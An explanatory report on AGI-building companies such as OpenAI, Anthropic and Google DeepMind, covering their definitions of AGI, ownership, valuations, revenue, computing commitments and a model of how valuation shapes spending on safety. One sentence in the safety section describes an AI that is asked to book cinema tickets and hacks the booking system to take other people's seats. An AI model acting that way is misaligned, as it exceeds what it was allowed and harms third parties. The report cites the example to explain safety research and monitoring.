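# Companies building artificial general intelligence: how their valuations and competition affect spending on safety

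## Which companies say they are building artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Narrow AI, by contrast, can do only a limited range of tasks, such as playing chess. General intelligence was a main goal of early AI research, but most researchers turned to narrower problems when it proved too hard. Today a small group of companies say they are building AGI, and investors value several of them at around a trillion dollars or more.

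Some of these companies also warn that the technology could do enormous harm. In its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Laws require only some of the work that would lower such risks, and the companies decide whether to pay for the rest. A very high valuation could push that decision either way, because a company worth a trillion dollars has a lot to lose in a disaster but also a lot to gain by beating its rivals.

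### What each company means by the term

Academic definitions of AGI are fairly uniform. In 2018 Everitt, Lea and Hutter described an AGI as a system that equals or exceeds human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a survey of experts by the Centre for the Governance of AI, uses almost the same wording. The companies set different thresholds for AGI, and they do not all measure the same thing.

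OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, adopted a charter in 2018 that defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web covered the charter that April in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018). A program that gives superb answers but needs a person to direct every step would not meet the definition, because it is not autonomous. Whether a system qualifies also depends on which work people pay for, and OpenAI doesn't specify whether that includes manual work.

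OpenAI has not kept to this definition. In 2024, its website described AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Sam Altman, its chief executive, has called AGI "a weakly defined term" and, in a quote published by the newsletter Forward Future, described it as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is much easier to meet than outperforming people at most paid work, so a company could announce AGI years earlier by using Altman's definition.

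Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets a lower bar for AGI than OpenAI's charter does. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". A system can meet this definition by matching people, and it doesn't have to do physical tasks. The paper treats the ability to plan and act unaided as something developers might combine with AGI, so a system that needed constant supervision could meet Google DeepMind's definition but not OpenAI's.

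Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the phrase "powerful AI". He defines it as a model "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics and engineering, and repeats this definition in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thinks it will probably resemble today's large language models, though it might have a different architecture or consist of several models working together. He calls the result a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and Axios explains in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that he means machines able to build things autonomously across many sectors. His definition requires more ability than Google DeepMind's definition of AGI, since most of the people such an AGI would match are not Nobel laureates.

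Superintelligence usually means AI that significantly exceeds human intelligence (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, uses the term "personal superintelligence" for something closer to an everyday assistant. In an essay of August 2026 he described an agent that works "24/7 on your behalf", and Osmonbekov (2026) reports that its duties include helping people to sleep, train and bake. These descriptions explain what the assistant is for but don't specify a level of ability that an outsider could check. An assistant that did all of this well might still fall short of AGI on Google DeepMind's definition.

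### Who has declared the aim

Companies use such varied terms that a search for "AGI" would miss some that clearly belong. A better test is whether a company, or a division of one, has committed to building AGI or something more capable. The commitment can appear in a charter, a legal filing, an official statement or the chief executive's declared aim. A forecast does not count, because someone can make one without building anything. An example is Amodei's statement that AI will probably surpass people at essentially everything within a few years if progress continues.

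OpenAI says in its charter that it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", and that it would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to get there. heise online, in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), argues that the company has since shifted its emphasis from AGI towards questions of power and the present. However, Altman (2026) restated the same mission in *Our principles* in April, adding the goal of putting "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and OpenAI (2026) repeated the mission in its policy agenda in June.

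Google DeepMind also says it is building AGI. Dragan and colleagues write of "building AGI responsibly", and one of them, Shane Legg, has the title of Chief AGI Scientist. The aim predates the laboratory's present form. Demis Hassabis, who runs it, has said that DeepMind's agreement to join Google included a commitment to pursue research into general AI.

The Hassabis remark comes from Anthony Aguirre's *Who's Involved?*, a collection of such statements from nine companies. Aguirre works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, and his collection appears to date from early 2025, judging by the models he names. The statements vary a good deal in strength, but two are very plain. Elon Musk gave his company xAI the "overarching goal" of building "a good AGI" that would try to understand the universe. Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of the former OpenAI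 scientist Ilya Sutskever, announced "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence".

Chinese companies' statements are softer. DeepSeek comes close to declaring AGI as its aim. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has described the company's goal as to "explore the essence of AGI", and the company has written of "our shared AGI goals". Eddie Wu of Alibaba said only that stronger models and more computing power would bring his company closer to AGI. For Zhipu AI, Aguirre cites the *South China Morning Post*'s description of the company's video-generation work as a pathway to AGI, rather than a statement by the company. Baidu is not on his list. Lockwood's notes on AGI predictions include a forecast by Baidu's chief executive that AGI is more than ten years away, rather than a stated goal of building it.

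Anthropic is harder to classify. Aguirre includes it but remarks that Amodei had not explicitly said that he wants to build powerful AI. The company's legal purpose is also inconclusive, because it doesn't specify how advanced its AI should be. Willison (2026) quotes its 2021 certificate of incorporation, which commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, keeps the phrase "advanced AI". The business plan is stronger evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of it as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI with less and less human help, and he reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A system that could run the whole of AI research would meet most of the definitions above, or soon produce one that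 did. On that basis, Anthropic belongs among the AGI companies even if it prefers another term.

| Company | Stated aim | Who stated it, and when | Standing | Strength of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "directly build safe and beneficial AGI" | OpenAI, charter of 2018 | Standalone company | Explicit |
| Google DeepMind | "building AGI responsibly" | Dragan and colleagues, April 2025 | Division of Google | Explicit |
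| Anthropic | "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" | Anthropic, October 2026 | Standalone company | Explicit in substance, without the term |
| xAI, now SpaceXAI | "to build a good AGI" | Elon Musk, by early 2025, in Aguirre | Part of SpaceX | Explicit |
| Meta | "to build general intelligence"; since July 2025, "personal superintelligence" | Mark Zuckerberg, in Aguirre and Osmonbekov | Division of Meta | Explicit, with a loose definition |
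| Safe Superintelligence | "a safe superintelligence" | Ilya Sutskever, by early 2025, in Aguirre | Standalone company | Explicit |
| DeepSeek | "explore the essence of AGI" | Liang Wenfeng, by early 2025, in Aguirre | Standalone company | Fairly explicit |
| Alibaba | Getting "closer to achieving AGI" | Eddie Wu, by early 2025, in Aguirre | Division of a retail and cloud group | Weak |
| Zhipu AI | A "pathway" to AGI | Press report, by early 2025, in Aguirre | Standalone company | Weak |

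Meta set out its current aim in July 2025, when Zuckerberg presented its new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a video that Fortune (2025) described. He published a letter the same week. PPC Land interprets the letter as a deliberate contrast with rivals who want AI to automate the economy centrally.

xAI's change of standing is more recent. It now goes by SpaceXAI, and the name places it inside SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Anthropic uses the same name in its prospectus for contracts under which it will pay up to $120.5 billion for computing power over terms that run into 2029, a figure that the Hindustan Times quotes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). One company in the race is therefore a major supplier to another.

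Microsoft, Amazon and Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, are not on Aguirre's list, but their absence is weak evidence of where they stand now. Microsoft announced a superintelligence team in November 2025, which would probably put it on a list drawn up today. Amazon has used the name AGI for the group that builds its models, but the name alone does not commit the company to building AGI. Amazon matters here mainly as a supplier, since Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with it over ten years. Thinking Machines is best left unclassified.

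Aguirre could name a current model for eight of his nine companies. The exception was Safe Superintelligence, which had promised a single product and not yet released it. OpenAI and Anthropic compete so closely that one firm's release can affect the other's results. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. The incentives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta matter most, because these companies combine an explicit aim of building artificial general intelligence with large models of their own and very large sums from investors.

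### How the field has changed since 2017

Lists like Aguirre's go back to at least 2017, when Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, tried to find every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) counted 45 projects in 30 countries. In 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated the exercise and counted 72 in 37 countries.

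Almost all of that increase came from a wider search. The later survey used new sources, including the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub. Its recount for 2017 found 70 active projects, not the 45 originally counted. The number therefore rose only from 70 to 72 over three years, as thirteen projects became inactive and fifteen appeared.

Fitzgerald and colleagues also used a looser test for inclusion than a declared corporate aim. A project qualified if it identified itself with AGI or did research towards something that people regard as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence, and if it had shown any visible activity in the previous three years. They left out projects that worked only on deep learning unless the project said it was trying to build AGI, which looks odd in hindsight because deep learning is the technique behind today's leading models. They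 did so because there were too many deep learning projects to survey individually, and because researchers disagreed about whether the technique could ever lead to general intelligence.

In 2020, about half of the projects to build artificial general intelligence were in private corporations and most of the others were in universities. The corporate projects included Microsoft's AI research group, Baidu Research and Tencent's AI laboratory. The four largest projects were DeepMind, OpenAI and two academic efforts in Lausanne to simulate the brain, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. More than half of all projects said that they wanted to benefit humanity. Few named profit as a goal, though Baum had cautioned in 2017 that many corporate projects presumably sought it. Most projects did no visible work on safety, but a cluster of companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, professed humanitarian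 goals and engaged with the subject.

More organisations may well say they are building artificial general intelligence than in 2020, but far fewer can compete to build it. The difference between the 72 projects counted in 2020 and the nine companies on Aguirre's list is not evidence of decline, because he collected declarations by companies, while the earlier surveys also included university groups and hobbyists. In 2020 the largest projects already had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Anthropic, founded in 2021, had by October 2026 made commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, by Mowshowitz's count, and no university laboratory can spend that much.

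### Is "AGI" a term for raising money?

Sceptics suspect that the term "AGI" is mainly useful for raising money, because the goal is large enough to justify almost any sum and too vague to give investors anything to check. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, said in remarks that Fortune (2025) repeated that AGI was too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically".

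Others look at what the language lets a company do. The news site The Decoder reads Altman's principles of April 2026 as a rationale for OpenAI's more unusual business moves. Altman offers a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and ordinary people having access to it. He leaves out a third possibility, a market with many competing providers. This omission lets OpenAI remain a central provider while presenting itself as a force for decentralisation. Anthropic attracts the same suspicion. A commentator in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the capitalised term "Company Purpose" in Anthropic's prospectus, which also warns that the company cannot assure investors that it will achieve that purpose.

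The companies have responded to some of these criticisms. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that a strict definition of AGI was not central to the laboratory's safety work, because the precautions it proposes apply to more than one definition. Altman partly agrees with the critics. Lockwood cites a CNBC report in which he called AGI "not a super useful term". He also writes in his principles that buying huge amounts of computing power while revenue is relatively small may look weird, but that it follows from OpenAI's belief in "universal prosperity". Anthropic declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times, citing rules that restrict what a company can say before a share sale.

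OpenAI adopted its AGI goal in its 2018 charter, well before it was worth anything like its present value, and Fitzgerald and colleagues still classed it as a non-profit in 2020. That counts against the idea that it invented the goal to please investors. But OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it expected to need "substantial resources", so it stated the goal and the need for money at the same time. The 2020 survey also found many projects that claimed a focus on AGI but showed no other sign of working on it.

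The objection seems right about the word but less convincing about the aim. Turner (2026), in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology*, points to what Anthropic told investors to expect, including possible cures for cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and contrasts this with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's view that AI is a "normal technology". Anthropic's expectations may be wrong, but when investors buy shares at a price that assumes such results, its managers have reason to pursue them quickly, whether or not the founders' original motives were sincere.

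### Safety, security and who pays

A few ideas from economics help predict how much those managers will spend on safety. A baker who runs a wood-fired oven in a row of joined houses can illustrate them.

**Safety work** at an AI company is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It consists of testing, safeguards, delay when something seems wrong, and alignment research, which tries to make a system pursue the goals that people intend. Dragan and colleagues give the example of an AI that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks the booking system to take seats other people already hold. One remedy they describe is a second AI that watches the first and blocks or reports any action it is unsure about. In a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 98% of the 51 experts who replied agreed at least somewhat that AGI laboratories should test for dangerous capabilities before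 release and let outsiders audit their models.

**Security work** protects models and company systems from theft, sabotage and unauthorised use. The most valuable thing it protects is a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Dragan and colleagues point out that someone with raw access to the weights could bypass the developer's safeguards, so a theft can undo years of safety work. According to CBS News, the threats Anthropic listed for investors include foreign states, disloyal insiders and people who apply for jobs under false identities.

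A fire that starts in a bakery may also destroy ten neighbouring buildings, but the baker bears only the loss of her own unless a court makes her pay for the others. Economists call the neighbours' loss an **externality**. An externality can also be a benefit, as when a clean chimney protects neighbours who paid nothing towards it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) sees the same gap in Anthropic's prospectus, which has very little about risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus for the public. The imbalance is expected, since securities law requires a company to inform investors, but it shows how a company can account carefully for its own exposure and still leave out most of the possible damage.

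Suppose a baker discovers a cheap way to prevent chimney fires and tells everyone. Any baker can now use it, including those who paid nothing, and one baker's use doesn't leave less for the others. That makes it a **public good**, so each baker is tempted to wait for another to do the research. A published method for detecting deception in AI models would also be a public good. A filter that works only on one company's product would not, since the benefit goes largely to that company and its users. In its charter, OpenAI committed to "providing public goods" for the path to AGI. It expected to publish less of its general research over time, for safety and security reasons, but thought that sharing its safety research would become more important.

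Finally, the baker might install sprinklers that no law requires, which is **voluntary provision**. She could do this to protect her own shop, because her customers prefer a careful baker, or because she likes her neighbours. Only the last motive gives direct weight to her neighbours' houses. A baker with a larger shop also has more to lose, so she will pay for more sprinklers even if she cares about nobody else.

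OpenAI's charter promises that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise is unusual because keeping it could mean giving up the chance to build AGI first, which investors have paid for. No law required it. OpenAI left the specifics to case-by-case agreements, and it has more than one definition of AGI, so how close a rival is depends on which definition is used.

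## What are these companies worth, and who owns them?

A company's valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Suppose a bakery has 90 shares and sells 10 new ones to an investor for $1,000 each. It now has 100 shares, so the sale implies that the whole bakery is worth $100,000. Investors call this the post-money valuation because it includes the $10,000 the bakery just received. The pre-money valuation, $90,000, excludes that cash. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which means the new investors bought almost 7% of the company.

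A company's implied value depends on which shares are counted. If the baker has promised her staff another 40 shares that they don't have yet, the bakery has 100 shares outstanding but 140 on a fully diluted count. The same price per share implies a value of $100,000 on the first count and $140,000 on the second.

Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day on the Nasdaq stock exchange. According to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026), that made the company worth about $1.27 trillion based on shares outstanding, or about $1.75 trillion fully diluted. Dividing these values by the share price gives roughly 13 billion and 18 billion shares. The larger count includes employees' stock options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and restricted shares, which employees receive only after meeting certain conditions.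 Amazon could also claim about 1.5 billion more shares by converting notes (loans it can swap for shares).

The smaller total is the right one for comparing Anthropic with Microsoft or Apple, because stock market values are usually calculated that way. The larger total is better for working out how much profit would justify the price, because most people with options will use them if the share price stays near this level. It overstates the value slightly, since option holders have to pay something for their shares.

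Comparing a fully diluted valuation with one that counts only shares outstanding causes mistakes. On 4 December Anthropic's shares closed at $126.00, and *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) put the company's value at about $1.66 trillion. The share price had risen by 30% since the $1.75 trillion valuation, but the December figure is lower because it counts only shares outstanding. The fully diluted equivalent is about $2.27 trillion.

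Both totals also value every share at the price paid for a small fraction of them. Anthropic (2026) reported that investors bought 1.127 billion shares in its initial public offering (IPO), which is less than 9% of those outstanding. If every owner tried to sell at once, they would get much less than $126 a share.

### How the valuations have changed

In May 2025, OpenAI was worth $300 billion, nearly five times Anthropic's $61.4 billion, according to Reuters figures cited in Mediafax's *Anthropic explodează*. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $183 billion that September, according to Sacra, a private-company research firm, and at $380 billion in February 2026, according to Galileo Research (2026). Its May 2026 funding round lifted its valuation above OpenAI's most recent one, $852 billion.

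| Company | Date | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 | $183 billion | Private round |
| Anthropic | February 2026 | $380 billion | Private round |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | $965 billion | Private round, post-money |
| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | $1.27 trillion / $1.75 trillion | First close, outstanding / fully diluted |
| Anthropic | 4 December 2026 | $1.66 trillion / about $2.27 trillion | Close, outstanding / fully diluted |
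| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | Sale of employees' shares |
| OpenAI | March 2026 | $852 billion | Private round |
| OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | $1.25 trillion | Private round, still open in early December |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $1.77 trillion | Price at listing |
| SpaceX | June 2026 | $2.1 trillion | First close |
| SpaceX | November 2026 | About $1.95 trillion | Market value |

OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation but is now working to raise $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. It had secured $15 billion of that by 12 November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which cites CNBC. Valuations in private rounds normally include options and promised shares, so the $1.25 trillion is best compared with Anthropic's fully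 diluted value. On that basis, Anthropic is now worth about 1.8 times as much as OpenAI.

SpaceX's figures come from Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. They are a poor guide to what investors think of its AI division, because most of the company's value may come from launching rockets and selling satellite internet access. Its income from Anthropic's computing contracts is also less secure than it looks. According to inter.capital, an investment blog, one contract that SpaceX disclosed in May is worth $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

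Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no share price of their own. Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth $3.49 trillion in mid-November, but that includes its search and advertising businesses. Among smaller private firms, Safe Superintelligence was valued at $32 billion in April 2025 and Thinking Machines Lab at $12 billion that July. Both figures are well over a year old and may be out of date, given that Anthropic's valuation rose more than ninefold in fourteen months.

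In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that three American companies would list at more than $1 trillion within the year. SpaceX did so that month and Anthropic in November. OpenAI isn't planning to go public before 2027, Mascarenhas and Lipschultz report in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*. Until OpenAI lists, outsiders will know far less about its finances than about Anthropic's.

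### Who holds the shares

Anthropic's largest shareholders are two of its competitors. Amazon holds 14.6% and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted all its notes, but for now it has chosen not to waive a cap on its stake that prevents this. Together the two companies have invested about $51 billion, and their shares were worth about $308 billion at the IPO price. These shares carry no votes, and the founders keep control through a separate class of shares.

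Amazon and Google also rent computers to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and sell models of their own. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that these overlapping roles create conflicts of interest. A company that owns part of a rival may also have less reason to compete hard with it. However, the stakes are small compared with the owners' other businesses. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* put Google's stake at around 4% of Alphabet's market value and Amazon's at around 5% of its own.

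Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of Anthropic's shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Google and the chipmaker Nvidia bought about $10 billion each, and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC bought the rest. Microsoft is also one of the largest owners of OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft received about 27% of the company and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26%, though later funding rounds have probably reduced both percentages.

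Several investment funds have also backed both OpenAI and Anthropic. Coatue, Sequoia and Founders Fund invested in OpenAI's autumn round, according to Mesazhi's *OpenAI arrin vlerësimin marramendës prej 1.25 trilion dollarësh*, an Albanian report based on Bloomberg's. Coatue and Founders Fund had joined Anthropic's round in February, and Sequoia helped lead the one in May. A fund that holds both doesn't need to guess which company will win. Some earlier investors have made large gains from Anthropic alone. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* lists a $1 billion investment by Menlo Ventures that had grown to $14 billion.

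Anthropic's seven founders together own about 10% of the company, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the IPO price, according to a Reuters calculation in The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder sold 3,378,378 shares in the offering for about $280 million, less than 2% of their individual holding.

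Employees' wealth is harder to total because much of it is in options and restricted shares. Financial Express credits Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, with about 9.5 million shares, but he owns only 153,960 of them outright, and the rest are options. At the IPO price, the whole holding would be worth nearly $790 million before subtracting the cost of exercising the options. Reuters expected the listing to create thousands of millionaires on paper. Many of the people who build and test the models therefore have a large personal stake in the share price. Another 5% of the shares will go to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*.

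Some of these owners cannot sell yet. Amazon must hold its shares for six months to a year, and other holders can sell in stages around Anthropic's first earnings reports. The research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the shares, and The National mentions the end of these selling restrictions alongside that prediction.

### How much OpenAI earns

Reports of OpenAI's revenue differ by almost $20 billion a year. In late September, Axios cited unnamed people who said the company's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters also cited an unnamed source, but reported annualised revenue of $50 billion for the same month, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*.

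Both figures are annualised projections, not money that OpenAI has earned over a year. To annualise revenue, a company projects a recent period's revenue over twelve months. OpenAI adds the revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

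The $70 billion figure may have begun as a forecast. The Paypers, a payments news site, reports that a Reuters source said OpenAI had told investors it had reached $50 billion and expected $70 billion by the end of 2026. The counting method could also explain part of the difference. OpenAI's measure covers sales on its own platform, and onvista's *OpenAI* (2026) estimates that including sales through other companies' platforms would raise it to between $61 billion and $63 billion. That is still below $70 billion, so the reports can't be fully reconciled.

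The lower figure has much better support. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in a November interview that the company ended the third quarter with close to $50 billion in annualised revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that revenue was still at that level at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target, and blamed much of the stall on a weak response to the GPT-6.2 model.

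Revenue of $50 billion a year also fits the quarterly results. OpenAI took in probably around $5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, about $6.7 billion in the second and $10 billion in the third. A fourth quarter at that rate would add $12.5 billion and bring the 2026 total to about $34 billion, close to the $35 billion that onvista gives as the expected total. At $70 billion a year, the total would be about $39 billion.

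Anthropic is ahead on all of these counts except the disputed one from September, where the comparison is unclear. It earned $17 billion in the third quarter, and its annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to finanzen.at's *Where Will Anthropic Stock Be in 5 Years?* (2026). About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI leaves out sales on other platforms, so the fairest comparison is between $81 billion for Anthropic and something over $60 billion for OpenAI.

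### Losses and commitments

Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Anews, a Turkish news site, attributes $94.3 billion of that loss to changes in the value of financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed to noteholders became more valuable, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company. Mowshowitz argues that readers should already count the notes as shares.

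The operating loss, which leaves these changes out, was about $1.3 billion over the nine months. That is small for a company of this size, and far less than the $8.06 billion it lost in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. But Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third, as its spending on computing rose from 48% to 58% of revenue.

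Anthropic's spending commitments are much larger than its losses. It has committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, up from the roughly $800 billion that Mowshowitz counted in its October filing. The total equals eleven years of revenue at the October rate. Much of it would also be difficult to get out of. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, whether or not it uses the computers.

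The near term looks more comfortable, with about $70 billion of the commitments due within twelve months. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it listed, by Mowshowitz's reading, and the IPO and private sale raised almost $118 billion more before fees. A shortage of cash would therefore be a poor excuse for cutting safety work in 2027. Later years are harder, since Anthropic expects to spend $451.6 billion of its total commitments before the end of 2030, according to finanzen.at. That averages more than $100 billion a year, which exceeds its present revenue.

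OpenAI has less revenue and loses far more money, according to the Wall Street Journal. It has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and about $750 billion of computing commitments to meet by the end of the decade. onvista calculates that OpenAI could take in $746 billion between 2027 and 2030, but only if revenue triples in 2027 and then grows by 40% a year. That would just about cover the computing commitments, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses.

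### What the prices assume

Investors often compare a company's value with its annual profit. A value of 25 times annual profit is fairly ordinary for a large company that is still growing. At that multiple, a value of $1.75 trillion requires an annual profit of $70 billion, and the December price requires about $91 billion.

Anthropic has never earned anything close to that. If it kept 20 cents of every dollar of revenue as profit, it would need $350 billion of revenue to make $70 billion, more than four times its October rate. To get there in four years, it would have to grow about 44% a year. Anthropic has grown far faster than this so far, but its quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and it has warned investors to expect a further decline. It would also have to spend a smaller share of its revenue on computing, which took 58% in the third quarter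 and left 42% for all other costs and profit.

Even a $70 billion profit would not be enough for someone who bought at the first day's close to make money. Anthropic doesn't expect to pay a dividend in the foreseeable future, so shareholders can gain only if the price rises. For that buyer to earn 10% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth about $2.8 trillion by late 2031. At the same multiple, that requires a profit of about $113 billion.

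Investors don't have to think this is likely. If Anthropic had a one-in-five chance of becoming worth $8.75 trillion and would otherwise be worthless, its average value would also be $1.75 trillion. Real investors presumably give some weight to both steady growth and something closer to AGI, but we can't tell from the share price how much they give to each.

Much of these companies' value depends on distant profits, so small changes in investors' mood can move it by hundreds of billions of dollars. In early October, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, according to The Paypers. A month later, after a company briefing and a sharp fall in technology shares, some were considering $1.1 trillion. Anthropic's share price ranged from $73.85 to $115.10 in its first seven days of trading, a difference of more than $500 billion in the total value of its shares. The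 company had not yet published any quarterly results as a listed company.

### Are suppliers inflating the prices?

The main reason to distrust these valuations is that some of the money invested in these companies returns to the investors. When Anthropic made its ten-year spending agreement with Amazon in April 2026, Amazon agreed in return to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, according to inter.capital. Amazon can count Anthropic's spending as revenue. Anthropic can use the investment to buy more computing power, build better models and raise money at a higher valuation, which makes Amazon's existing stake more valuable. Between January and September 2026, Amazon recorded gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, and Lichtenberg attributes most of the gains to Anthropic.

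The financing can be tied directly to the purchases. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon's filings show a credit facility for Anthropic that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. A supplier in this position can profit from the sales even if it overpays for the shares, so its willingness to pay a high price is weaker evidence of the company's worth than an ordinary shareholder's would be.

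But suppliers' money can't account for most of Anthropic's business. Amazon and Google have invested about $51 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to pay them at least $231 billion, so most of that money must come from other sources. Over the previous year, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. No customer provided more than 10% of Anthropic's revenue, though the five largest together provided about a quarter.

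The listing is also a better test of the price than the private rounds were. Suppliers bought $26 billion of shares, but other investors bought $93.5 billion at the same price of $83 a share, and orders reached six or seven times the number of shares available. These other investors had no computers to sell to Anthropic, so circular financing doesn't explain their demand. They could also be wrong about the price, and some may have bought mainly because they feared missing out.

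The circle may matter more as a source of risk than as an explanation of the current price. If an AI company's growth disappoints, its suppliers lose both expected sales and the value of their stakes, and they may then have less to invest in the next round. Investors sold shares in companies tied to OpenAI after the report that it had missed its target. Shares in SoftBank, one of its backers, fell by as much as 10% in Tokyo, and Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD lost around 8% on 4 December. Anthropic's shares rose by 4.1% the same day, which suggests that investors expected it to win some of the business OpenAI was losing.

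## Does a high valuation give a company more reason to prevent a disaster?

A company worth $1.75 trillion has more to lose than one worth $175 billion, so it has more reason to pay for safety work. But it counts only its own loss, and other people could lose far more in an AI disaster. A simple model of one company with no rivals gives a rough estimate of how much a higher valuation narrows the gap between these losses.

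### A model with one company

Suppose the company is worth V, and a disaster caused by its AI would destroy that value and also do harm worth L to everyone else. The company can spend an amount s on safety. The more it spends, the lower the chance of a disaster, p(s). Its total cost is the spending plus the expected loss, which is the chance of a disaster multiplied by what the company would lose. It therefore chooses s to minimise

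s + p(s)V

Society would also count the harm to others, so it would choose s to minimise

s + p(s)(V + L)

How far apart these choices are depends on how well safety spending works. A convenient assumption is that each extra dollar removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains:

p(s) = p0·exp(−ks)

Here p0 is the chance of a disaster if the company spends nothing, and k measures how effectively spending reduces that chance. If each billion dollars halves the risk, for example, a 5% risk falls to 2.5% after the first billion and to 1.25% after the second.

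The company should keep spending until one more dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly a dollar. An extra dollar lowers the risk by k·p(s), which is worth k·p(s)·V to the company. Setting this equal to 1 gives the risk at which the company stops, and doing the same with V + L gives the risk at which society would stop:

Company: p = 1/(kV)

Society: p = 1/(k(V + L))

Dividing the first by the second removes k. The company accepts (V + L)/V times the socially best risk.

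The table applies this to a disaster that does $5 trillion of harm to others. It assumes that the risk starts at 5% and halves with each billion dollars spent on safety, but the ratios in the last row don't depend on either number.

| | Company worth $175 billion | Company worth $1.75 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| What the company spends | $2.6 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Risk the company accepts | 0.82% | 0.082% |
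| Socially best spending | $7.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| Socially best risk | 0.028% | 0.021% |
| Company's risk divided by best risk | About 30 | About 3.9 |

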